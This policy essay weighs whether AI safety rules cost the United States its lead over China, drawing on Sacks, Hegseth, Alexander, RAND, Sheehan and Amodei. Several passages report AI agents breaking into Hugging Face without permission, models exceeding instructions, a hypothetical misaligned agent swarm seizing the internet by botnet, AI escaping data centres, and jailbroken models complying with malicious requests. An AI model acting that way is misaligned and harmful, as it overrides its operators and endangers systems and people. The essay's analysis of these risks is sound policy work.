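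That July, the White House turned the idea into a programme with *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan presents AI as a race for global dominance, in which "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, was one of the officials who signed it. In June 2026, after leaving that post, he objected to "an FDA for AI", an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him as saying, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

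### The steps of the argument

These officials rarely set out the whole argument in one place, but their statements fit together roughly as follows:

1. The United States leads China by only a few months.
2. Safety rules would use up a good part of that time.
3. China would not slow down to match.
4. The country that has the most capable AI first will gain an economic and military advantage that lasts.
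5. It would be worse for Americans, and probably for everyone else, if that country were China.

If all five claims are true, the United States should avoid rules that slow its developers down.

The length of the lead is a question of fact, though people measure it differently. Sacks put it at three to six months in June 2025 (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). By his own rough estimates, the lead had grown a year later, and he argued against heavy regulation both times. He became more worried in July 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on Frontend Code Arena, a platform for evaluating AI models. Kimi K3 also beat leading American models on several other tests (Axios, 2026, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*). These results don't show that it is ahead overall.

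How much time a rule uses up depends heavily on the rule. A standard FDA review of a new medicine takes about ten months to a year, longer than the lead Sacks described. But a comparable review of AI models would only delay their release, so the lead in capability would shrink by much less than the length of the review. A limit on computing power would reduce capability more directly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Sacks attacked Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a moratorium on building data centres as part of a "fit of pessimism", according to Fortune (2026). His argument is much stronger against a moratorium like that than against a requirement to test models.

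The claim that China would carry on regardless depends on the Chinese government choosing to continue and on Chinese companies being able to. ChinaTalk disputes that the companies would be able to, arguing that Chinese laboratories learn so much from American models that an American slowdown would hold them back too.

The claim that a lead brings lasting advantage is a forecast, and it seems the hardest of the five claims to test. The White House expects the advantage to come from the spread of American technology. Once foreign companies have built their products on American chips and models, switching is expensive, and American standards become the normal ones. This depends on how many people use a country's AI, which a few months' lead at the frontier may not decide. People who expect AI to take over much of AI research can make a stronger claim. Better models would then speed up work on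 the next models, and a six-month lead could become too large for a rival to close. If progress stays gradual, the same lead may be worth little more than six months of extra sales. Early leads did not prove decisive in the space race, to which the White House compares AI. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first person into orbit but still lost the race to the Moon.

The last claim is mostly a judgement about values, because it compares life under American and Chinese leadership in AI. It also contains a factual question about which country would be more careful. Someone could worry about Chinese leadership even if Chinese engineers were very careful, since a dictatorship with reliable AI could use it to control its own people and threaten others. Fears of an accident and fears of a dictatorship need different evidence, and people who warn about China don't always say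 which they mean.

### Trump and Sacks on slowing down

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny. The heads of several rival companies backed him. Trump replied the next day that the United States was leading China and said "frankly, I want to keep it that way", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He accepted that the government could set some guardrails, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen". He also suggested that winning would help address the risks.

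A day later Trump called the warnings "a hoax" during a phone call with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also quotes his view that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

Trump made two separate arguments, that the risks of AI are a hoax and that safety rules could cost the United States its lead over China. If the risks are a hoax, safety rules waste money whether or not China is close behind. But the race is a reason to hesitate over safety rules even if the risks are real, because a rival might reach the same dangerous technology first. The race argument is therefore strongest without the hoax claim, and it has to persuade people who take the risks seriously.

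Sacks took a different line from Trump. He told the companies that he supported a decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but that they should "stop pretending" they needed anyone's permission. He pointed out that they already had a selfish reason to be careful, since a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous legal claims. He also suspected the leading companies of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would hold back newer rivals. Trump had asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Strict rules might ruin the leading companies and mild ones might protect them, but the same rules seem unlikely to do both.

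Sacks's support for voluntary restraint may look odd, since he thinks every month counts. It makes sense if only one company slows down, because other American companies keep going and the national lead hardly changes. But Amodei wanted all the leading companies to slow down. If they did so voluntarily, the country would lose as much time as under a law with the same effect. Sacks could reply that companies can quickly end a voluntary slowdown if China gets too close, while a law takes time to repeal.

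### The military version

Armed forces have a better reason than most customers to fear delay, since soldiers may die if the enemy has better equipment. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, based its AI strategy on this fear in January 2026. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a memorandum to senior leaders and commanders that "speed wins" and told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

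Hegseth ordered that the department be able to deploy suppliers' latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use, along with contracting and hiring. A new board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services would have to permit "any lawful use", which would override the usage limits developers set for safety.

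The strongest form of the military argument is that an army learns about a new tool mainly by using it. Hegseth wanted feedback from operators within days, and updates faster than an enemy could adapt. An army that waited for a nearly perfect model might enter a war with an old one and no experience of how it fails. Commanders made a similar argument when they resisted locks on nuclear weapons.

But the memorandum doesn't estimate either risk, and their relative size surely depends on the task. Hegseth wanted to give AI models to the department's three million staff, many of whom would presumably use them for office work, where an error in a summary might waste an hour. He also wanted AI agents to support commanders in tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the process of finding and attacking a target. An agent that misidentifies a target could kill civilians or American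 troops, and a later software update could not undo that. It would be reasonable to accept imperfect alignment for office work but refuse it for military operations.

Inkstick criticises the strategy for measuring success by how fast the department adopts AI rather than how reliable the AI is. The criticism is mostly fair, since Hegseth asked for monthly figures on deployment speed and said nothing comparable about error rates. But he also asked for measures of each system's effect on military missions, and an unreliable system should do badly on those if the department measures the effects honestly.

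The White House had been more cautious six months earlier. Its Action Plan warned that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence "where lives are at stake". It recommended that the Pentagon's advanced research agency lead a research programme on understanding and controlling models, so that the armed forces could use AI more fully. On this reasoning, poor alignment slows adoption, because commanders will hesitate to rely on a system they cannot predict. Hegseth's instruction to accept the risk might get commanders to use such a system sooner, but it would not make the system more predictable.

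### Rules for the people who use AI

A country can also lose its advantage if rules discourage schools, hospitals and businesses from using AI. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that this is a more serious danger than the cost of safety laws for a few large developers. He divides the race into computing power, models and applications, and thinks the United States is well ahead in the first two. He sees China's best chance in applications, where it could accept models a year or two behind the American ones and put them to work sooner in factories, robots and drones.

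Alexander contrasts two kinds of state law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the biggest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about dangerous results. He estimates that this adds about 1 percent to the cost of training a model. The Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024, instead applies to organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. They would have to assess their systems for discrimination every year, tell the people affected that they were using AI, and let them appeal.

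Even a small compliance cost from a Colorado-style rule can deter an organisation from using AI. Suppose the yearly assessment costs $10,000. A frontier developer would hardly notice, but a clinic that expected AI to save it $8,000 a year would not use it. If thousands of clinics and small firms made the same choice, the country would lose much of the benefit of having better models, and measures of its lead in capability would not show the loss.

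The White House also described slow adoption as the main bottleneck, especially in large organisations. The causes it listed included a complicated set of regulations, public distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". Some rules could help with the last of these. A hospital that does not know who is liable for an AI system's mistake may wait longer to adopt it than one with a clear standard to follow. Rules on users therefore do not always slow adoption, and the details of the Colorado law matter more than the fact that it regulates them.

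The contrast also doesn't settle whether Colorado's rules are worth having. Alexander treats discrimination as a matter of AI ethics, separate from the loss of control that concerns him most, but a faulty system that wrongly denies someone a job or medical treatment may do serious harm. His point is about where the costs fall. If he is right, people who want to protect the American lead should focus more on rules for users, whereas Sacks' warning about "an FDA for AI" and Trump's response to Amodei were mainly about developers.

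### Selling chips to the rival

Some of the people who say the United States cannot spare a month also want to sell advanced chips to China. As Trump's adviser, Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. Huang has warned that China is "nanoseconds behind" and wants to sell it more Nvidia chips. In January 2026, the United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, to China.

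Alexander finds this combination hard to take seriously. On Astral Codex Ten, he cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the government allowed sales of the advanced chips then under discussion, the ratio would fall to about 2. He estimates that safety laws, including the next round advocates might ask for, would add at most 2 percent to training costs, which would reduce a tenfold advantage only to about 9.8. If the laws added ten times as much, the advantage would still be about 8.3.

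These figures are projections, and the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off buying the H200 to protect its own chip industry. Approval may therefore have changed the balance less than Alexander feared. But according to 80,000 Hours, besides buying chips directly, Chinese companies rent Nvidia's best chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, and American rules do not forbid this.

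Supporters of chip sales reply that if Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips, they stay dependent on American technology and Chinese chipmakers lose customers. This fits the White House's idea that the largest ecosystem wins, so a person can consistently oppose safety rules and favour chip sales. But that person then has to treat the lead at the frontier as less urgent, because the same chips help Chinese laboratories close the gap. Beijing's instruction to hold off buying the chips also suggests that China does not intend to stay dependent.

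Another defence is that too large an American lead would frighten China into working harder to catch up. As Alexander points out, anyone who wants a modest lead for that reason can hardly object to safety rules on the grounds that they would shrink it.

Critics have also questioned Sacks' motives. 80,000 Hours cites a *New York Times* finding that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he was shaping AI policy. Sacks says that ethics officials approved his arrangements, and he told Bloomberg, "I consider myself to be a China hawk" (*Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance*, 2025). His investments are a reason to check his claims carefully, but they don't show that the argument is wrong. Not everyone who makes the argument favours chip sales. The Action Plan, which Sacks signed, also calls for stricter enforcement of the chip controls and for closing their loopholes.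 The charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to someone who wants both light regulation and tight export controls.

### Why not bind both countries?

If the problem with restraint is that China would not share it, a rule that binds both countries would seem to solve it. They could slow down by the same amount and keep the gap between them about the same. Even Pause AI, a group that wants to halt frontier development, is mainly asking for a treaty that China would also sign. Amodei's proposal in September included negotiations with China.

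Sheehan thinks a binding agreement between Washington and Beijing probably isn't possible for now, though smaller ones may be. Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground* reports that in May 2026 Sacks predicted Chinese models could have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, and thought the two governments might find common ground. But a common interest in preventing cyberattacks by criminals falls far short of an agreement to limit AI development.

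Cheating on an agreement to slow down is also a serious worry. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they cannot show whether the engineers inside are training a forbidden model. The United States would be worst off if it stopped while China secretly continued. This risk is a good reason not to slow down for long on a promise alone, but it does not justify refusing to negotiate or neglecting ways to check what the other side does.

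Some supporters of the race would probably reject a common rule even if China kept it. In the Action Plan, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and a treaty that preserved a six-month lead would not give him that. If he also believes that winning helps address the risks, slowing both countries down would only postpone the solution. In his view, a long slowdown diverges from the national interest whatever China does. For someone who worries only that China would cheat, a slowdown coincides with the national interest in the weak sense, and better ways of checking compliance could change their mind.

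Both groups have a reason to support location tracking for AI chips, which Alexander expects safety advocates to push for. Governments could use it to monitor a future pause. They could also use it to stop chip smuggling into China, which would protect the American lead even if the two countries never reached an agreement.

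## The case that safety serves the national interest

Safety measures other than chip tracking could also help the United States compete with China. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that safety laws slow American developers so little that it is too early to say whether they shrink or widen the country's lead. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, claimed in *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) that there was "no real tradeoff" between AI safety and national security.

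People who argue that safety serves the national interest give four main reasons. Defences that stop an AI system from escaping also stop spies. Armed forces can make full use of a system only if it is reliable. People adopt technology sooner if they trust it. Preventing a bad accident also prevents a public backlash that could halt the industry.

### Keeping AI in and spies out

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. Alexander calls it the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation in force and credits the safety movement for it. He points out that a secure data centre is harder for a hostile AI to escape and for Chinese spies to hack. But the law sets no minimum security standard, so its benefit depends on whether disclosure pushes companies to improve.

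Researchers at RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry about protecting model weights. Their report cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a stolen copy might cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would avoid the cost of training and could ignore the developer's restrictions. A rival government that stole the best American model, and had enough chips to run it, would eliminate the American lead until the next model appeared.

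Some defences work against both spies and runaway AI systems. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a company can slow any attempt to copy them out by capping how fast data leaves its data centre. At one megabyte a second, one terabyte would take more than 11 days to leave, which gives the security team time to notice. The cap works the same way whether a spy or the model itself is sending the data.

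However, an AI system can do damage without copying its weights elsewhere. A cap on outgoing data might not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, since an attack can require sending very little data. Preventing such attacks means cutting off agents' internet access or monitoring what they do, and neither measure does much to stop an employee from selling secrets.

The RAND study described 38 ways to steal model weights and five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The lowest level is meant to stop opportunistic criminals, and the highest is meant to stop the best-resourced states. Frontier companies are now at roughly level 3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. That should disrupt criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a determined state, the attacker that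 matters most in a race between countries.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND researcher Nevo argues that market forces alone will not make model weights secure enough, even though companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. A company that loses its weights to China may lose sales, but its home country may also lose a military advantage, which never appears in the company's accounts. This externality gives a government that cares only about competition a reason to require more security than companies would choose.

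The highest levels of security could slow research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the framework from weights to the methods that make AI systems better, which are harder to guard because an engineer can reveal one in a short conversation. The first two levels mostly build on ordinary company practice, but protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Vannevar Bush thought that scientific progress depended on free exchange among researchers. If he was right, a country could lose more from such restrictions than it would have lost to spies.

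Distillation, which requires only a model's answers, also limits what this kind of security can achieve. CNAS (2026), an American national security think tank, warns that distillation gets around the defences companies have built to protect their weights. Just Security notes that outsiders find it difficult to measure how much a rival gains this way. It is therefore also difficult to say how much of the American lead better-guarded weights would preserve. There is also no point in guarding copies of a model's weights once its developer has published them.

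### Systems that armed forces can rely on

Hegseth told the American armed forces to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, had argued in 2025 that lowering safety standards to win a race would weaken the armed forces it was meant to help.

In established safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept, as Starr described for nuclear power. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. The standard can be numerical. On one four-level scale, a system at the lowest level may fail up to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and a system at the highest level no more than 0.01 percent.

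Supporting such a figure takes a lot of testing. Engineers relying on trials alone would need about 3,000 in a row without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and about 30,000 for less than once in 10,000. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and wartime conditions are difficult to reproduce.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that the companies apply the terms of safety engineering to weaker methods. A safety case, for example, is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target, but Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set the target for how robust a model must be. Companies also argue that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" but don't define catastrophe or say what probability of it they would accept.

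"Red-teaming" has also changed meaning. In cybersecurity, it means a realistic staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to an intruder, but AI companies use it to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to general benchmarks, because a model's score on a set of puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can identify a target. Aviation authorities, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

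Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this harms the armed forces in two ways. Officers who approve a system may wrongly believe it has passed the usual tests. Military systems built on commercial models also share those models' vulnerabilities, and an enemy might tamper with the public data used to train them. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

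They also describe how Israel has used AI in Gaza, where its forces relied on models with poor Arabic to transcribe and translate intercepted calls. The forces estimated how many civilians were near a target from mobile phone data, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none. Errors compound when one system's output feeds into another. If each of four steps is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all four will be right only about 81 percent of the time.

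Khlaaf and Myers West are nearly as critical of the "AI safety" field as of the companies. They think research on alignment and dangerous capabilities focuses too much on what a model intends or might do in general, and too little on the harm a particular system can cause in a particular job. They also argue that speculation about existential risk has helped justify the race and has separated the word "safety" from its older meaning, so that Vance could dismiss safety as hand-wringing in the same speech in which he called for "reliable power plants", even though power plants are reliable largely because of safety engineering.

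This part of their argument has held up less well because they wrote before the incidents of 2026, in which agents broke into outside systems without permission. A model that exceeds its instructions is now an ordinary engineering hazard, which a safety case for a military agent would have to cover. Tests for dangerous capabilities also have a different purpose, which is to help determine whether a developer should release a model to the public at all. An army needs alignment research as well as the older methods.

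Their main argument applies less to office work than to weapons and targeting. They also don't compare armed forces that tested AI thoroughly with those that did not, so the claim that careful testing wins wars rests on reasoning and individual cases. An army at war might reasonably accept a flawed tool if the alternative is worse.

The Center for AI Policy claims that required testing would not delay the armed forces, because the government could arrange access to models before their public release. That may be true of tests that a developer runs before selling a model to the public, but Khlaaf and Myers West want tests of the military system itself, and these would delay its use. They would say that a commander gains very little from getting an unproven system early.

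### Trust and the spread of AI

Klaassen and McDonald argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) that a country gains more from using AI widely than from having slightly better models, and that people will resist AI if they do not trust it. They therefore see independent testing and open governance as preconditions for adoption.

In the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. China has also put technology to use quickly. It has more industrial robots at work than the rest of the world combined, and DeepSeek's models have reached 260 hospitals. In the United States and Europe, about 40 percent of firms have made AI part of their work.

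These figures are at most weak evidence that trust and adoption occur together, because a count of robots in one country and a share of firms in another measure different things. Adoption may also produce trust, since people often become comfortable with a technology by using it.

The figures are even weaker evidence on whether safety rules cause trust. China does have strict rules, which fits the theory that rules build trust. Sheehan calls them the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models, and says they did not dramatically slow innovation. But Klaassen and McDonald themselves offer other explanations for the difference in trust. Many Chinese people have watched digital technology improve their daily lives over two decades, while many Westerners associate it with stagnant wages and insecure work. The political systems also differ, and people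 under an authoritarian government may be careful about what they tell a pollster.

Polling by the United Nations Development Programme finds that trust in AI is highest in low-income countries, few of which are known for strict AI regulation. This suggests that rules are not the main cause of trust in AI. Distrust also doesn't necessarily keep people from buying AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more revenue than their Chinese competitors, although some of that revenue comes from abroad.

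Better evidence would come from a study that followed hospitals or firms before and after a testing requirement and compared them with similar ones that never had one. Klaassen and McDonald cite no such study, and the Center for AI Policy says only that testing "could increase" public trust. The effect seems most plausible where buyers cannot judge quality themselves. A small hospital, for example, cannot run its own trial of a diagnostic model, so an independent evaluation gives it information it would otherwise lack. A rule that most people never hear about, such as SB 53's reporting requirement, probably has little effect on public trust.

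### Avoiding a backlash

Governments often overreact after a disaster. Alexander fears that even a small one could harm the AI industry as the attacks of September 11, 2001 harmed aviation. His example is terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon that sickens a handful of people. He thinks safety rules would probably be worth it if they halved the chance of a catastrophe in the near future and added only 1 percent to training costs.

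Nuclear power offers some support for this case, because a country's industry can suffer for an accident abroad and its rivals may recover sooner. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan eventually shut down all its reactors for a time. Germany closed eight reactors soon after the accident and the last three in 2023, though its own had not failed. China stopped approving new plants but resumed the following year.

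The events of 2026 suggest that it would take more to provoke a backlash than Alexander feared, at least under the present American government. After the Hugging Face attack, President Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An accident that killed people might well produce a different reaction.

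Rough arithmetic shows how much delay this argument can justify. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an accident that would halt American AI development for a year, and a rule would cut that chance to 5 percent. On average, the rule saves 5 percent of 12 months, or about 18 days. A country that cared only about its lead should accept the rule if it delays progress by less than 18 days, and otherwise reject it. The numbers are invented, but they show that the argument works well for rules that cause little delay and depends on whether the rules make accidents less likely.

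American rules would also not prevent an accident in China, which could alarm the American public just as Fukushima alarmed Germans. The United States therefore has a competitive reason, as well as a humanitarian one, to want Chinese AI to be safe.

### Safety in parallel

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" is a way to pursue safety without a treaty, with each government acting for its own security. Contact between the two governments is meant to help each build safer systems and see what precautions the other takes. Officials could meet in a formal dialogue, and outside experts could discuss less sensitive topics unofficially.

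Sheehan would start with ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. American researchers have more experience with these tests, while China has more experience registering and regulating models. He also thinks Chinese researchers may make the next breakthrough in safety, in which case the United States would gain by hearing about it.

A method for detecting a dangerous ability can help someone build it, so Sheehan proposes a test for what to share. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he thinks the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. The percentages are illustrative, because neither safety nor capability has an agreed scale. But ten techniques that each made a model 2 percent more capable would together make it about 22 percent more capable, so the two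 governments would need to watch the total as well as each exchange.

The military case for safety also complicates this test. If armed forces can do more with reliable AI, a technique that makes Chinese models more reliable may also strengthen the Chinese army. Ding described the same dilemma with nuclear locks. The safest techniques to share are probably those that prevent accidents but add little to a system's usefulness in war, such as ways to detect that an agent has escaped its operators' control.

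Sheehan does not expect the two governments to trust each other. An American official can learn from a long conversation whether the Chinese side has thought seriously about a risk, even without believing its promise to test for that risk. He also opposes any deal in which China does more on safety in return for looser controls on American chips, because a government that adopts safety measures only as a concession is unlikely to work hard at them. If such a deal is all China wants, he says, the United States should walk away.

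The talks that followed have kept fairly close to this plan. According to Stanciuc (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed in September 2026 that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, and he kept chip controls out of the discussion. Days later the governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing models before release, but warned that "our interests will not always coincide".

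The United States and China promised more cooperation on AI at a summit in Shenzhen on November 19 but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Washington had tightened its restrictions on technology for China only days before, so chips still strain relations even though they have been kept out of the talks.

An incident channel also depends on domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. A government cannot warn its rival about an accident that its own companies have hidden from it. These rules would be useful even if the other country never used the channel.

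Alexander suggests that American rules could also influence the debate in China, where some people worry that safety would make their country lose the race with the United States. If America took safety seriously, they might find it easier to argue for caution. This is possible, but he offers little evidence for it, and Chinese officials could equally treat American caution as a chance to catch up.

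### What these arguments leave out

The main objection to this case is that it supports only some kinds of safety practice. A company can guard its weights while training new models at full speed. An army can test a targeting system for months without slowing work on the next model. These measures may well coincide with the national interest in the strong sense, but the case for them gives a country little reason to pace development.

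The risk of a backlash does not justify much pacing either. In the example above, even a rule that removed the entire 10 percent risk would save only 1.2 months on average, so a country that paused for six months would expect to lose more time than it saved. Such a pause would save time overall only if an accident were much more likely or the halt after an accident were much longer.

Limits on use are also hard to defend as serving the national interest. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said AI companies face a trade-off between preventing misuse and making their products easy to use. Broad limits also slow the spread of AI through the economy. It is easier to justify limiting only the skills that would help an enemy, such as breaking into hardened systems.

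A supporter of pacing could reply that security and reliability take time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some of the strongest protections might take years to prepare, and Sheehan says that even the world's leading AI scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful. If models improve faster than developers can secure them, a country may have to slow down to get the benefits described in the rest of this section. And if an accident led to permanent loss of control over AI, the harm would be far greater than that of losing a year's progress.

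Those replies do not show that a slower country would keep its lead. Alexander accepts that future safety rules might be strong enough to slow American AI substantially, perhaps around the time in the 2030s when China overcomes its chip shortage. He thinks the threat of Chinese dominance would then become a relevant objection to those rules.

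## The case for securing a lead first, and doubts about the race

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants American companies to slow down by more than the arguments about theft, reliability and backlash would justify. He thinks the United States can do this safely as long as the delay is shorter than its lead over China. A longer lead would allow more time for safety, so he also wants the United States to get further ahead.

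As recently as January 2026, Amodei said at the World Economic Forum that slowing down was impossible because adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). By September he had changed his mind, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

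Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to help researchers learn how dangerous models would behave. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so developers could use extra time well.

He proposes three steps, which could overlap. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access much like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has committed to this step on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, even though compliance would be hard to check.

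The lead matters most in the second step, when American companies would have slowed down and Chinese ones might not have. Amodei therefore wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" to give them "breathing room", in a passage quoted by Qian. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

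### How far a seven-month lead would stretch

Suppose American models are seven months ahead, meaning that Chinese developers at their current speed need seven months to reach the level of today's American models. If American developers stopped completely, China would catch up in seven months. If they worked at half speed, they would lose half a month of lead every month, and China would catch up in 14 months. In both cases, the United States would give up seven months of progress before China caught up.

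This assumes that China moves at the same speed whatever the United States does. It might slow down, because Chinese laboratories learn from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely. China might also speed up, for instance by concentrating its chips in one project. To find how long the lead lasts, divide it by the difference between the two countries' speeds:

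| American speed | Chinese speed | Months until China draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Unchanged | 7 |
| Half | Unchanged | 14 |
| Half | Three-quarters | 28 |
| Half | One and a quarter | About 9 |

A government would also have to know how long its lead is. If it believed it was seven months ahead but was only four months ahead, working at half speed would use up the lead in eight months. A government with a seven-month lead that wanted to stay three months ahead could give up only four months.

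Amodei hopes that slowing down would allow "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A seven-month lead is too short for that if China keeps going at the same speed. The United States would need a lead of 12 to 24 months, a rival that slowed down too, or an agreement.

### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes a lead of the same length. The company lays out two possible versions of 2028. In the better one, the American government has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster.

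Anthropic also wants the larger gap for safety. It argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. The company also expects Chinese developers to be less careful. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models.

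These figures raise concern about misuse, but they are weaker evidence about loss of control, since a model that refuses to help criminals might still exceed its instructions. Anthropic also fears that the Chinese Communist Party could use powerful AI to repress people on a scale that human police cannot manage, a fear that better testing in China would not remove. It points to the surveillance the party already uses in Xinjiang.

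The paper says much more about gaining a lead than about using it. In the better scenario, American laboratories are still releasing far stronger models in 2028 and their lead is still growing. Democracies use the time to set rules and norms, but the paper does not say that developers slow down. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025, Amodei called the chip controls "existentially important", some 20 months before he called for pacing. He wanted a lead for other reasons before he wanted to use any of it to slow development. A government could therefore adopt all his recommendations on chips without ever slowing development.

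Anthropic would also profit from the policies it recommends. In its better scenario, Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies, which would leave Anthropic with fewer and weaker rivals everywhere else. Curbs on distillation would protect its main product. Amodei said in a July letter that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, according to *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026). But a chip shortage would hurt many of the companies that publish such models, because so many of them are Chinese.

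Anthropic claims that a lack of chips holds China back, and executives at leading Chinese laboratories have said the same, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from Anthropic. Anthropic's self-interest is more of a worry for claims that outsiders can't check, such as its judgement that a large lead would make Beijing more willing to cooperate on safety.

### Qian's question

Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that the United States would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that stricter controls on chips and distillation would widen the US lead and make the country more comfortable with pacing AI development. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

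Anthropic doesn't answer Qian's question by giving a range of 12 to 24 months, because it doesn't say at what point developers should start to slow down. Without such a point, any lead can seem too small. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet Qian keeps hearing that China is catching up. She thinks many Americans are still shocked by DeepSeek's success in early 2025 and suspect that China has some hidden strength that the tests miss. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development.

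She therefore asks whether each of China's supposed strengths would help it overtake a slower United States. On talent, 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025, despite the prominent returns to China that people cite. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much, and a shortage of computing power leaves their researchers less room to try new ideas. Qian concludes that talent would make little difference during a period of pacing.

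Her figures describe people who had already moved to America, so they miss students who never leave China. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China and that a growing number stay there to work. This trend could matter a good deal over ten years, but it probably wouldn't change the result of a slowdown lasting one or two.

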